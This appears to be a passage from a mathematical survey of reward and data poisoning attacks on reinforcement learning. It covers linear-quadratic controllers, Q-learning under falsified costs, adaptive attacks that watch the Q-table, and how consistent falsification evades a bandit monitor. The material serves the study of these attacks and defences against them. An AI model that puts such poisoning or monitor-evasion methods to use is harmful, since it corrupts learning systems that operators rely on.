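As written, the attack on the regulator is not convex, for two separate reasons. One is the Riccati equation, in which the unknown matrices multiply each other. Fixing the target solves this, just as it did for the table. With $K^\dagger$ and $k^\dagger$ as known numbers, the equations become

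$$(E+\gamma B^\top XB)K^\dagger=-\gamma B^\top XA,\qquad X=D+\gamma A^\top X(A+BK^\dagger),$$

and similarly for $k^\dagger$ and $x$. All of them are linear in $E$, $D$, $X$, $d$ and $x$. Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020), in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint*, use the same kind of equations to test whether a given controller is optimal for any quadratic loss. In their own problem $K$ is unknown as well, so the convexity disappears and they have to settle for an approximate method.

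The other obstacle is the learner's fit to the rewards. In the tabular case the learner took a plain average, but here it solves a least-squares problem with constraints on $D$ and $E$, nested inside the attacker's problem. Ma and colleagues move those constraints to the outer problem. This leaves the inner fit unconstrained, so the attacker can replace it with the condition that its derivatives are zero, which is again linear.

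Moving the constraints makes the problem stricter. Ma and colleagues illustrate this by minimising $(a+3)^2$ over $a\ge0$, which gives 0. Minimising without the constraint gives −3, and imposing $a\ge0$ afterwards leaves no solution. Similarly, the convex version allows only false rewards whose unconstrained fit satisfies the learner's constraints, so it may miss an attack that changes the rewards less. It always has a solution, however, if the attacker derived the target from a permissible loss function, because the attacker can then use the rewards that this loss would give.

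### The vehicle

The test system is a simulated vehicle of mass 1 that moves on a plane with friction. The controller sets a new force every 0.1 seconds. The true loss penalises distance from the origin, speed and force, so the optimal controller drives the vehicle to the origin and stops it there. Ma and colleagues generated 400 records by applying random forces to a vehicle that started at position (1, 1), and gave them to a learner that used a discount factor of 0.9. The learner recovered very nearly the true optimal controller from this clean data.

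The attacker wanted the vehicle to stop at (0, 1) instead. Changing the 400 rewards produced the target controller, to the precision shown. The change had a norm of 0.73, compared with 112.94 for the original rewards. A typical reward was between 5 and 6 in size and changed by about 0.04. In the sparse version, the attacker changed only 10 of the 400 rewards, by 5.44 in total, compared with 2,088.57 for the original rewards, and the vehicle's path was much the same.

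Ma and colleagues describe this as a dramatic change in behaviour from a slight change in the rewards. It is fair to call the reward change slight, but the target policy was about the easiest one available. The attack changes the matrix $K$ by only a fraction of a percent, so the vehicle responds to its position and speed almost exactly as before. Only the constant force $k$ changes substantially, from almost nothing to 1.35 in the vertical direction. At (0, 1) that force exactly cancels the pull of 1.35 towards the origin, so the vehicle comes to rest there. The experiment does not show how much the rewards would have to change to alter how the vehicle steers.

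The sparse attack is also easier to spot than the number of changed records suggests. The clean rewards in this simulation contain no noise, so all 400 lie exactly on one quadratic function of state and action. Ten altered rewards would stand out from any quadratic the learner fits. In the dense attack, no rewards stand out, because the false rewards all lie exactly on another quadratic. Any deviation from it would increase the Euclidean norm of the change, which the attack minimizes, without affecting the fit. Huang and Zhu require the falsified data to be consistent with a quadratic in this way, partly to avoid detection. With this requirement, their problem is convex without any tightening. In their vehicle simulation, falsifying the cost data by 2.296% was enough to send the vehicle to a dangerous position.

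### Changing the states instead

Ma and colleagues could treat the estimated transitions as constants because their attacker changed only rewards. King, Do and Chen (2023), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Learning for Linear Quadratic Control Systems via State Manipulation*, studied an attacker who falsifies the recorded states, for example by tampering with a sensor. False states alter the learner's estimate of $A$, so the attacker must choose $A$ and the long-run loss matrix together. These two unknowns multiply each other in the constraints even when the target controller is fixed. King and colleagues therefore alternate between adjusting each one while holding the other fixed, but this method is not guaranteed to find the smallest change to the data that achieves the attacker's goal.

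In their example with four state variables and two controls, the learner came close to the target controller, with a largest error of 0.14 on an entry of 9.36. However, the false dynamics were far from the real ones, with one entry of $A$ going from 0.11 to 2.57. *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control* (2025) continues this line of work with a deceptive input signal that corrupts the data so that the learner converges to a suboptimal policy chosen in advance.

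False state records can also lead a learner to choose a controller that leaves the real system unstable, an outcome that false rewards are badly suited to producing. A learner with true state records has a roughly correct model of how the system moves, so it will normally choose a controller that keeps the system stable, even if false rewards give it a strange goal. False state records can make that model wrong, and the learner may then choose a controller that stabilises the modelled system but not the real one. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) gives a procedure for constructing such records from the original data, without knowledge of the true system.

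## When do false cost signals mislead Q-learning?

An attacker on a Q-learning agent has no stored file to edit and must falsify the feedback as it arrives. Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, worked out which Q-values such an agent ends up with. They had the control of physical systems in mind, with an intruder on the line between the sensors and the controller, and they followed the control engineers' habit of writing costs, or negative rewards. The agent then looks for the action with the smallest Q-value:

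$$Q^*(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\min_{a'}Q^*(s',a').$$

In the example with states A and B, the cost is −1 for staying and 0 for moving, and the Q-values are −10 for staying and −9 for moving.

### Why consistent falsification lets the learner settle

Huang and Zhu call an attack stealthy if the agent receives the same false cost every time a state-action pair recurs. A single table $\tilde c(s,a)$ then describes the attack, and the agent's updates don't use the true costs. The agent is therefore running ordinary Q-learning in an environment with the same transitions and the costs $\tilde c$, so the standard convergence theorem applies. If the false costs are bounded and the learning rates have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares (as with $1/t$), the Q-table converges with probability 1 to $\tilde Q^*$, the only table that satisfies the Bellman equation with $\tilde c$ in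 place of $c$.

The limit doesn't depend on the agent's initial Q-table, so the attacker has to keep falsifying costs for as long as the agent keeps learning. If the true costs return while the agent is still learning under such a schedule, the Q-values converge back to $Q^*$.

The proof assumes that the learner updates every entry of the table at every step, with a simulator supplying the next states. A real agent, which updates one entry at a time, reaches the same limit if it tries every action in every state infinitely often, but it may take far longer. Theory for such agents under attack is still developing. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) gives error bounds in that setting for a version of Q-learning designed to resist corruption.

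Consistent falsification is enough for Q-learning to converge, but it isn't necessary. In *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, Maity and Mitra (2024) consider an attacker who replaces the reward with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Q-learning still converges, but to the Q-values for the average of the true and false rewards. An attacker who can interfere in only 1% of steps could therefore raise the average cost of staying by 0.5 by adding 50 in those steps. Because the false rewards can be any size, Maity and Mitra conclude that Q-learning can converge to values arbitrarily far from the true Q-values even when $\varepsilon$ is small.

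### How far the Q-values can move

Let $\delta$ be the largest change the attacker makes to any cost, and $D$ the largest resulting difference between $\tilde Q^*$ and $Q^*$. Subtract one Bellman equation from the other. The immediate costs differ by at most $\delta$. The best values in the next state differ by at most $D$, and the equation multiplies them by $\gamma$. So $D\le\delta+\gamma D$, which gives

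$$D\le\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, false costs that are each off by up to $\delta$ can shift a Q-value by at most $10\delta$. An attacker reaches this bound by adding $\delta$ to every cost, but that shifts all the Q-values equally and does not change the policy.

Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, restate this result as "No Butterfly Effect". They also prove a bound with the same factor for temporal-difference learning, which estimates the long-run cost of a fixed policy. In their example, a learner fits a quadratic curve to the long-run costs of 20 states in a row. Falsifying only the last state's cost, from 1 to 20, distorts the estimates for other states too.

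The name fits the Q-values better than the policy. As the 2019 paper also notes, Q-tables that lead to different policies can be arbitrarily close together, so when two actions have nearly equal Q-values, a tiny falsification of the cost can change which one the agent prefers. The agent's safety therefore depends on the gaps between action values in its true Q-table.

Take the state where the target action is worst placed, and let $g$ be the amount by which its Q-value exceeds the smallest one there. As in the lower bound that Ma and colleagues derived for stored data, one of those two Q-values has to move by at least $g/2$, so the attacker must change at least one cost by

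$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,g.$$

Huang and Zhu define the robust region as the set of cost tables less than this distance from the true one. No false cost table in this region can produce the target policy.

Zhang and colleagues later obtained the same threshold without requiring the attack to be consistent. They compare the attacked agent with two imaginary agents that take the same steps. One always receives the reward plus the attacker's maximum change, and the other always receives the reward minus that change. The imaginary agents' Q-values both converge, and the attacked agent's Q-values stay between them even if the attacked agent's never converge.

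In the two-state example, the gap is 1 in each state, so the radius is 0.05 for any target policy that includes moving. For the policy "move in A, stay in B", this radius is exact, because an attacker can succeed by raising the cost of staying in A by slightly more than 0.05 and lowering the costs of moving from A and staying in B by the same amount. For "always move", no attack works until some cost changes by more than 0.5, ten times the radius. Like the bounds for the batch attack, the radius reflects only the worst state. Attacks that stay inside the robust region fail, but attacks that leave it may also fail.

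### The exact conditions

To know whether an attack succeeds, let $V(s)$ be the discounted cost of following the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ from state $s$ under the false costs:

$$V=(I-\gamma P_{\pi^\dagger})^{-1}\tilde c_{\pi^\dagger},$$

where $\tilde c_{\pi^\dagger}$ lists the false costs of the target actions. Theorem 2 of Huang and Zhu states that Q-learning ends with the target policy if and only if

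$$\tilde c(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')>V(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every } a\neq\pi^\dagger(s).$$

In words, departing from the target policy for one step must cost more than following it. Because $V$ is a linear function of the false costs, these conditions are linear inequalities, and an attacker who knows the transition probabilities can check them before falsifying anything. They match the batch attack's constraints, except that they have no margin. Huang and Zhu define the attacker's problem as finding the smallest change that satisfies them, but without a margin no smallest change exists.

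In the two-state example with "always move" as the target, the inequality for state A becomes

$$\tilde c(A,\text{stay})>\frac{\tilde c(A,\text{move})+0.9\,\tilde c(B,\text{move})}{1.9},$$

and the one for B is the same with the letters exchanged. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the two costs of moving. If the attacker treats the states alike, both inequalities say simply that staying must be dearer than moving. The true costs are −1 and 0, so it is enough to raise each cost of staying by just over 0.5 and lower each cost of moving by the same amount. The four changes together have a Euclidean norm of just over 1, as in the batch attack with a tiny margin.

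An attacker can also predict the effect of a small falsification without solving the problem again. As long as the best action in every state stays the same, the Q-values are linear in the costs. A false cost for an action the agent's policy uses also changes the values of other states, whereas a false cost for an unused action changes only the Q-value for that state and action. The slopes change only where the policy changes, so each Q-value is piecewise linear in any single cost.

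### Control of only some states

An attacker may be able to falsify costs in only some states. In those states, it can raise the cost of every unwanted action as high as necessary, so the inequalities there are easy to satisfy. They are harder to satisfy in the remaining states, where the costs are genuine. But the values $V$ in the remaining states also depend on the costs the agent incurs after it enters the controlled ones, which the attacker can change.

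Theorem 3 of Huang and Zhu gives a condition under which this influence is enough. If some adjustment to the false costs of the target actions loosens every inequality in the uncontrolled states at once, the attacker can scale it up until all of them hold, whatever the true costs are. Whether such an adjustment exists depends only on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the target policy, and standard optimisation software can check it.

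Suppose the attacker in the two-state example can falsify only the costs at A and still wants the agent to move in both states. It can do this by lowering the cost of moving from A to anything below about −2.11. The agent then moves from A because of the low cost, and moves from B to get back to A. The attacker falsifies only one of the four costs, but has to change it by more than four times as much as it changed each one before.

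The condition fails when the target policy requires conflicting changes to the costs. Suppose there is only one controlled state, and the target policy sends the agent towards it from one uncontrolled state and away from it in another. The attacker can make the controlled state more or less attractive, but neither change helps with both choices. The attack might still work for particular true costs, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The attacker also can't influence the agent's choice in a state from which the agent can never reach a controlled state.

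### The water reservoir

Huang and Zhu illustrate the theory with a hydroelectric reservoir that has three water levels. At each level, the agent opens a valve, which sends water through a turbine, or keeps it shut. At the highest level, keeping the valve shut always leaves the reservoir full, and opening it lowers the water to the medium level with probability 0.7. At the lowest level, opening the valve always leaves the water there, and keeping it shut lets the reservoir refill. The discount factor is 0.8. With the true costs, the agent learns to open the valve at the highest and medium levels and shut it at the lowest.

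The first attacker wants to change the policy only at the highest level, so that the valve stays shut there. Under that policy the reservoir eventually fills up and never empties. The true cost is then 30 per step, or 150 in total after discounting, compared with −26.6 from the same level under the optimal policy. The Q-values of the two actions at the highest level differ by 35.32, so the robust region has a radius of $\tfrac12\times0.2\times35.32\approx3.53$. Huang and Zhu conclude that an attacker who can change one cost by at most 3.5 cannot succeed.

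The certificate is correct, but it greatly understates how hard this attack is. Solving the inequalities for this target shows that an attacker free to alter all six costs would have to change at least one of them by more than 17.66. One who could alter only the cost of shutting the valve at the highest level would have to cut it by more than 35.3, from 30 to below −5.3. The certificate's bound is five times too low in the first case and ten times too low in the second.

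In the full attack, the target policy is to shut the valve at the highest level and open it at the other two. The attacker picks false costs of 3, 2 and 1 for the target actions, uses the inequalities to compute how high the false costs of the other actions must be, and adds a margin to them.

| Water level | Valve | True cost | False cost | Learned Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | shut | 30 | 3 | 15 |
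| Highest | open | −5 | 10.86 | 18.46 |
| Medium | shut | 6 | −1.34 | 8.15 |
| Medium | open | −10 | 2 | 7.14 |
| Lowest | shut | 0 | 0.34 | 5.99 |
| Lowest | open | 0 | 1 | 5 |

At every level the target action now has the smaller Q-value, so the attack succeeds. (The stated recipe adds 1 to each threshold, which would give 8.4 instead of the table's 10.86, but any cost above 7.4 works there.) From the medium level, the reservoir runs down to the lowest level with probability 7/8 or fills up with probability 1/8, and then stays there.

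The attacker could produce the same policy by falsifying costs only at the highest level, for example by setting them to 10 for a shut valve and 43 for an open one. These costs are high enough that the agent opens the valve at every other level to keep the water low. If the reservoir does fill up, the agent leaves the valve shut because opening it has the higher cost. Costs at one level can thus determine what the agent does at another, so an operator who checks only the level where the agent sets the valve wrongly may find nothing wrong with the costs there.

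The case study uses invented transition probabilities and costs, and its model, with three states and two actions, is far simpler than a real reservoir. It also gives the limiting Q-values but not how long the agent takes to reach them. The study is best read as a worked example of the theorems.

### How stealthy is a stealthy attack?

Huang and Zhu describe consistent attacks as hard to detect, but their definition does not limit the size of the change. The attack in the table is consistent, yet it cuts one cost by 27 when the original costs ranged from −10 to 30. It also turns the profit from generating electricity at the highest level into a loss. An engineer who knew roughly what the costs should be would notice both changes. Even the smallest attack on this target has to change some cost by more than 17.66.

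An attacker who falsifies costs consistently can evade a monitor that compares an action's recent costs with its earlier ones. Wang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits*, built such a monitor for bandits. It keeps the running averages of each arm's rewards and raises an alarm if they lie too far apart to have come from a single distribution. In simulations it usually caught the attack of Jun and colleagues, which changes rewards by varying amounts. But if the attacker subtracts the same amount from an arm's rewards from the first pull onwards, all of that arm's running averages fall by that amount. The differences between them stay the same, so the monitor is no more likely to raise an alarm than if the rewards were genuine.

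Wang and colleagues object that earlier reward-poisoning attacks on reinforcement learning, including the 2019 one, ignored the possibility of a detector. The objection is fair in that Huang and Zhu never specify what the defender looks at. Their definition also fits poorly where genuine costs are noisy. Taken literally, it requires the attacker to report exactly the same number each time, and the missing noise would be a clue to the attack. Adding a fixed amount to each noisy cost would hide the attack better and lead Q-learning to the same limit as falsifying the average cost by that amount.

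The 2020 chapter's definition also allows the false cost to depend on the next state. This gives the attacker more ways to disguise the falsification but no more control over the final Q-values, which depend only on the average false cost for each state and action.

Consistency also slows an attack. Zhang and colleagues argue that making the false reward depend only on the state and action "severely harms attack efficiency". When they ran such an attack for 100,000 steps on their row of five states, the agent's Q-table disagreed with the target policy in an estimated 9,430 of those steps. For an attack that also took the current Q-table into account, the figure was 30.4. The comparison favours the second attack, which could change each reward by up to 1, while the limit for the first was 0.2. But they also prove an upper bound on the consistent attack's time that grows exponentially with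 the number of states, and their experiments show growth of that kind. The consistent attack is slower because its false rewards are fixed, so it cannot change them during learning to steer the agent towards states it has yet to visit. Huang and Zhu's analysis leaves out this delay because it updates every entry of the Q-table at every step.

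## What does an attacker gain by watching the Q-table during learning?

A consistent attack gives the agent the same false reward every time it takes a given action in a given state, however much the agent has learned. Zhang and colleagues set out to measure what an attacker loses by ignoring the agent's learning. They call an attack non-adaptive if the false reward depends only on the current transition, and adaptive if it also depends on the agent's current Q-table.

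*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) applies the same distinction to agents that learn "in context". Such an agent is a trained network that adapts to a new task by reading a record of its recent actions and rewards, while its weights stay fixed. It has no Q-table to watch, so the paper's adaptive attacker reads the agent's past interactions instead.

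### What the attacker sees and wants

At each step the agent takes an action, the environment produces a reward $r_t$ and a next state, and the attacker changes the reward to $r_t+\delta_t$ before the agent updates its table. The attacker knows the environment and every setting of the Q-learning algorithm, and sees the current Q-table. It cannot foresee random events, such as when the agent will explore. Its one constraint is a cap $C$ on the size of each change, so that $|\delta_t|\le C$ at every step. (Zhang and colleagues write $\Delta$ for the cap, and $\Delta_1$ to $\Delta_4$ for the thresholds that follow.)

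The target policy can be partial. For each state, the attacker lists the actions it would accept, and where it does not care, it accepts all of them. The states in which it rejects at least one action are the target states. The cost of an attack is the expected number of steps on which the Q-table disagrees with the target:

$$J=\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\mathbf{1}\big[\,Q_t\text{ ranks a rejected action first in some target state}\,\big].$$

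A step counts towards the cost $J$ even if the agent is far from the state in question. An attack is feasible if $J$ is finite, meaning the agent eventually adopts the target policy and keeps it.

In the attacks studied by Ma and colleagues and by Huang and Zhu, the attacker minimised the size of the change to the rewards. Here that size is capped and the attacker minimises time. It can change any number of rewards without penalty, for as long as the agent learns.

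### How far the Q-values can wander

Under an adaptive attack, the reward for the same action can differ at every visit, so the usual convergence theorem no longer applies and the Q-values may never converge. In the example with states A and B, where $\gamma=0.9$, an attacker could add $C$ to every reward until all the Q-values were nearly $10C$ above their true values. The attacker could then subtract $C$ from every reward until the Q-values were nearly $10C$ below their true values, and start again. With a learning rate that shrinks like $1/t$, the swings continue forever, though each takes longer than the last.

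The Q-values cannot go any further than that. The proof uses the two imaginary agents mentioned earlier, which start from the same table as the real agent and take the same steps. One of them always receives $r_t+C$. Suppose that at some step, every entry in its table is at least as high as the matching entry in the real table. Both agents then update the same entry, mixing its old value with the reward plus the discounted best value in the next state. The old value, the reward and the best next value are all at least as high for the imaginary agent, so its new entry is too. By induction, no entry in the imaginary table ever falls below the matching entry in the real one.

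The imaginary agent's rewards are consistent, so its table converges, to $Q^*+C/(1-\gamma)$. The other one, which always receives $r_t-C$, gives the matching lower limit. Apart from an error that vanishes over time, the real table therefore satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a)-\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\ \le\ Q_t(s,a)\ \le\ Q^*(s,a)+\frac{C}{1-\gamma}.$$

### Four thresholds

Each Q-value ends up in a band of width $2C/(1-\gamma)$ around its true value. If the true values of two actions differ by more than this width, their bands do not overlap and the attacker cannot reverse their order for good. This leads to two safety thresholds. One uses $m$, the smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state. The other uses $g$, the amount by which the target action trails the best one in the state where it does worst:

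$$C_1=\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,m,\qquad C_2=\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,g.$$

If the cap is below $C_1$, the agent eventually learns its true optimal policy whatever the attacker does. If the cap is between $C_1$ and $C_2$, the attacker may disturb the agent's choices in some states but still can't achieve the target, because in the worst state the agent eventually always prefers another action. For attackers with higher caps, later researchers changed the learner. *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats defence as a repeated game against an adaptive attacker, and *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* allows false rewards that depend on the whole history of learning.

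An attack is certain to be feasible if the cap exceeds

$$C_3=\tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,g.$$

To show this, Zhang and colleagues start from the true Q-table. In every target state, they raise the values of the accepted actions by $C/(1+\gamma)$ and lower the values of the rejected ones by the same amount. Ma and colleagues proved that every table of Q-values corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the attacker can compute the rewards that produce the new table. None of them differs from the true reward by more than $C$. These false rewards stay fixed throughout learning, so the attack is non-adaptive, and the agent's table converges to the one the attacker designed.

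This construction uses the attacker's whole allowance, so a larger allowance gives the target actions a bigger lead. Huang and Zhu look for the smallest consistent attack, which leaves any extra allowance unused. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect their construction to be faster in most cases, though they suspect there are exceptions.

The last threshold, $C_4$, applies to the fast adaptive attack and has no formula. When the cap is above $C_4$, the attack can make every change it needs in full. Zhang and colleagues found $C_4$ by simulation for the row of five states with a goal at the right end.

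| Threshold | Guarantee | Value on the five-state chain |
|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ | Below it, the agent learns its true optimal policy | 0.0069 |
| $C_2$ | Below it, the agent never settles on the target policy | 0.0069 |
| $C_3$ | Above it, a non-adaptive attack succeeds | 0.132 |
| $C_4$ | Above it, the fast adaptive attack succeeds | 1 |

A short calculation reproduces the first three values. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent receives a net 0.9 on reaching the goal, which is the reward of 1 minus 0.1 for the move. The leftmost state is four moves from the goal, so walking right from there has a value of $0.9^4-0.1\,(1+0.9+0.81)\approx0.385$. Walking into the wall once and then going right has a value of $-0.1+0.9\times0.385\approx0.247$. The gap is 0.139, and multiplying it by 0.05 and 0.95 gives 0.0069 and 0.132. The two safety thresholds coincide because the leftmost state has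 the smallest gap and is the only state where the target differs from the optimal policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that this target is therefore the easiest to reach on this chain, in the sense that no other has a lower $C_2$.

### Two quantities behind three sets of bounds

$C_2$ and $C_3$ already appear, in a different form, in the batch attack. Theorem 2 of Ma and colleagues bounds the cost of the cheapest change to a stored dataset. If the attacker measures cost by the largest single change ($\alpha=\infty$), the factors that depend on the amount of data become 1. If the margin $\varepsilon$ also shrinks to zero, $\Delta(\varepsilon)$ becomes $g$, and the theorem reads

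$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,g\ \le\ \text{largest change to any reward}\ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,g.$$

The left side is $C_2$ and the right side is $C_3$. Huang and Zhu's robust region also has radius $\tfrac12(1-\gamma)g$ in the same norm.

The results agree because the proofs share the reasoning behind the batch bounds. Some Q-value must move by at least $g/2$, and a lemma of Ma and colleagues converts that distance between Q-tables into limits on the rewards. Zhang and colleagues cite this lemma in their proof for $C_3$, while Huang and Zhu proved the lower half independently.

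The papers prove the lower bound for different attackers. Ma and colleagues proved it for an attacker who edits a file before learning starts, and Huang and Zhu for one who falsifies costs consistently. Zhang and colleagues extended it to every attacker who respects the cap, including one who watches the Q-table and never repeats a false reward. The bound stayed the same, so seeing the table makes no difference below $C_2$.

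In the two-state example, $g$ is 1 for the target "always move", so the bounds are 0.05 and 0.95. A consistent attack needs changes of just over 0.5. The upper bound is too high because the construction behind it changes one reward much more than the other. The construction lowers the value of staying from 10 to about 9.5 and raises the value of moving from 9 to about 9.5. This also lowers the best value in the next state from 10 to 9.5, which takes $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ off the value of moving. The reward for moving therefore has to rise by $0.5+0.45=0.95$, while the reward for staying only has to drop by 0.05. Splitting the change equally between the two rewards reduces the largest change to just over 0.5.

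In this problem, even an attacker who watches the Q-table can't make the agent permanently prefer moving in both states with reward changes smaller than 0.5. Watching might still let the attacker succeed sooner. To see why the limit holds, suppose that from some step on, the agent prefers moving in both states. The false reward for moving is at most $C$, so in the long run moving is worth at most $10C$. Staying once earns at least $1-C$, plus 0.9 times the value of moving, so the agent keeps preferring to move only if moving is worth at least $10(1-C)$. Both conditions can hold only if $C\ge0.5$.

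### Why a non-adaptive attack can take so long

The false rewards of a non-adaptive attack take effect only as the agent collects them, and the agent has to try every action in every state many times before its table gets close to the one the attacker designed. The covering time $L$ is the number of steps the agent needs, from any starting point, to try every action in every state at least once. Using a convergence rate that Even-Dar and Mansour proved in 2003, Zhang and colleagues find that their attack needs at most on the order of $L^5$ steps to succeed. For an $\varepsilon$-greedy agent, $L$ can grow exponentially with the number of states.

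In the chain example, the agent moves right under the target policy from every state except the leftmost one. It explores with probability 0.1, and half of its random moves go left, so it moves left with probability 0.05. Starting next to the goal, it needs 20 steps on average to get one state further left. It usually moves back right from there, so reaching the next state takes another 400 steps on average, and reaching the leftmost one takes another 7,620. The agent therefore needs 8,040 steps on average to reach the only state where the attacker wants to change its behaviour. One more state in the chain would add about 145,000 steps, and each further state would multiply the time by about 19.

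The non-adaptive construction, run with a cap of 0.2, had a cost of about 9,430 steps on this chain, of the same order. This does not follow from the theorem alone, because $L^5$ is only an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues do not prove that every non-adaptive attack needs exponential time, and an agent that has learned little may reach the leftmost state early by chance. Their claim that non-adaptive attacks are exponentially slow rests on this example and on experiments with longer chains.

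### Leading the agent to one target state at a time

The fast adaptive attack gets round the problem by giving the agent temporary reasons to go where the attacker needs it. Its basic tool changes the ranking of actions in the state the agent is in. Let $q$ be the value that the entry for the agent's action would have after an update with the true reward. If the action is one the attacker wants, the attacker adds just enough to put it ahead of all unwanted actions by a small margin $\eta$:

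$$\delta_t=\frac1{\alpha_t}\Big[\max_{a\text{ unwanted}}Q_t(s_t,a)-q+\eta\Big]_+.$$

If the action is unwanted, the attacker subtracts just enough to push its Q-value below that of the best wanted action. An agent that never explores learns the wanted action in a state after at most $|A|-1$ visits, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, because each visit demotes one more unwanted action. If the agent explores at rate $\varepsilon$, the expected number of visits is at most $|A|/(1-\varepsilon)$.

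Because the change to the reward is divided by the learning rate $\alpha_t$, an agent that learns more slowly would be harder to steer under the same cap. Suppose the agent in the two-state example has learned the true values of 10 and 9 and stays in A. To lower the value of staying to 8.9, the attacker has to take 1.1 off the entry. This requires changing the reward by 1.22 at a learning rate of 0.9, but by 11 at a rate of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues used a constant rate of 0.9 in all their Q-learning experiments, so a single false reward could almost overwrite an entry, though their theorems about the first three thresholds assume a rate that decays over time.

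Using this tool to teach the target policy straight away would not work on the chain. The agent would learn to walk right, away from the leftmost state, and if it never explored, it would never reach that state. The fast adaptive attack therefore handles one target state at a time. It teaches the agent a temporary policy that takes the shortest route to that state, then teaches the target action once the agent arrives. In target states already handled, the temporary policy keeps the target action, so later lessons do not undo earlier ones.

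The order in which the attacker targets the states also matters. If it first taught the agent to walk right in the second state from the left, the agent would turn back before reaching the leftmost state. The attack therefore starts with the target state farthest from where the agent begins. On the chain, it first makes walking left attractive everywhere, then teaches the agent to walk into the wall in the leftmost state, and then works back to the right, restoring the original behaviour one state at a time. The attacker can thus remove the false rewards for walking left as it goes, while a non-adaptive attacker would have to leave them in place.

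### What the polynomial bound requires

Zhang and colleagues bound the cost of this attack for $k$ target states and episodes of at most $H$ steps:

$$J\ \le\ \frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\Big(k\,|S|\,H+D_\varepsilon\,\big(|A|/\varepsilon\big)^{k}\Big).$$

The first term in the brackets covers the episodes in which the agent is still learning a temporary policy. The second covers its travel to the target states. $D_\varepsilon$ is the longest expected travel time between any two states for an agent that heads for its destination but still explores at random. If the route passes through a target state that the attacker has already attacked, the action the agent learned there may take it the wrong way. The agent then gets past only when it explores in the right direction, so each such state can multiply the travel time by $|A|/\varepsilon$.

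The bound is polynomial in the number of states only if the cap is above $C_4$, the episodes are not too long, $D_\varepsilon$ is polynomial (as it is in grid worlds), and the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of $|S|$. Even then, the polynomial can have a high degree. With four actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $k=\ln|S|$, the factor $(|A|/\varepsilon)^k$ alone is about $|S|^{3.7}$.

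The bound doesn't account for the order in which the attack visits the target states, so it is very loose on the chain. The target policy there prescribes an action in all four states before the goal, so $k$ is 4. This gives a bound of more than a million steps, but the attack took about 30.

Zhang, Bharti and colleagues (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning*, took up the same problem with a helpful teacher in place of the attacker. Their results show how much of the cost is due to travel. A teacher who can put the agent in any state at will needs at most $|S|(|A|-1)$ steps on average to teach a whole policy. A teacher who controls only the rewards has to wait for the agent to walk to each state, and in the worst case needs a number of steps of the order of

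$$|S|\,|A|\,H\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\min}}\right)^{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of moves to the state that is hardest to reach and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. An almost identical lower bound shows that no teacher of this kind can do much better.

The hard case is a corridor of $D$ states in which any wrong move or unlucky transition traps the agent in a dead end until the episode ends. With $D=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the agent gets through about once in 8 attempts if correct moves always work, but only about once in 8.6 million if they work half the time. Adaptive attacks can therefore need exponential time as well. The bound for the fast adaptive attack includes this difficulty only implicitly, through $D_\varepsilon$.

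The later result, however, does not limit the number of target states. Zhang, Bharti and colleagues arrange the states as a tree of shortest routes and teach each branch from the tip inwards, so later routes never pass through a state the teacher has finished with. If every state is only a few moves away and transitions are reliable, an attacker could use this method to impose a complete policy quickly. The condition that targets be sparse therefore comes more from the earlier proof than from the problem itself. But this analysis lets the teacher give rewards of any size, and it left open the case of capped rewards, which an attacker usually faces.

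### Experiments on chains

The agent in these experiments starts with a Q-table of zeros, explores with probability 0.1 and uses a discount factor of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues estimated each attack's cost over 100,000 steps and, on the chains, averaged it over 1,000 runs.

On the five-state chain, the fast adaptive attack took 30.4 steps and the non-adaptive construction took 9,430, but these figures are hard to compare because the caps differed. Attacks that a computer optimised separately for caps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 are more informative. The optimised non-adaptive attacks were slow at every cap and improved only a little as it rose, so the lower cap does not explain why the non-adaptive construction was slow. The optimised adaptive attack took only 13 steps at a cap of 1, but its advantage shrank with the cap, and at 0.1 it did no better than the non-adaptive one. To attack quickly,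 an attacker needs both to see the Q-table and to be able to make large changes. With a cap of 1, it can make the reward for walking into the wall as large as the reward for reaching the goal.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the attacks they tried were feasible even at a cap of 0.1, because the costs stayed far below 100,000. That is more than a finite run can show. At that cap, the attacker can raise the reward for walking into the wall from −0.1 to at most 0, so walking into it forever is worth at most 0. Even if the attacker lowers every reward on the way to the goal by 0.1, walking right from the leftmost state is worth $0.385-0.1\times(1+0.9+0.81+0.729)\approx0.04$. An agent that keeps exploring should eventually learn this and go right again. The smallest cap at which the target can last on this chain is about 0.103. The experiment does support their weaker claim that $C_3$,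 which is 0.132, is higher than necessary.

Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks on chains of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12 states with a generous cap of 2. The cost of the best non-adaptive attack they found grew roughly exponentially with the length of the chain, while that of the adaptive attacks grew linearly. Since nearly every state on these chains is a target state, the linear growth also shows that the fast adaptive attack can work even when the conditions of its theorem are not met.

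### Training a program to attack

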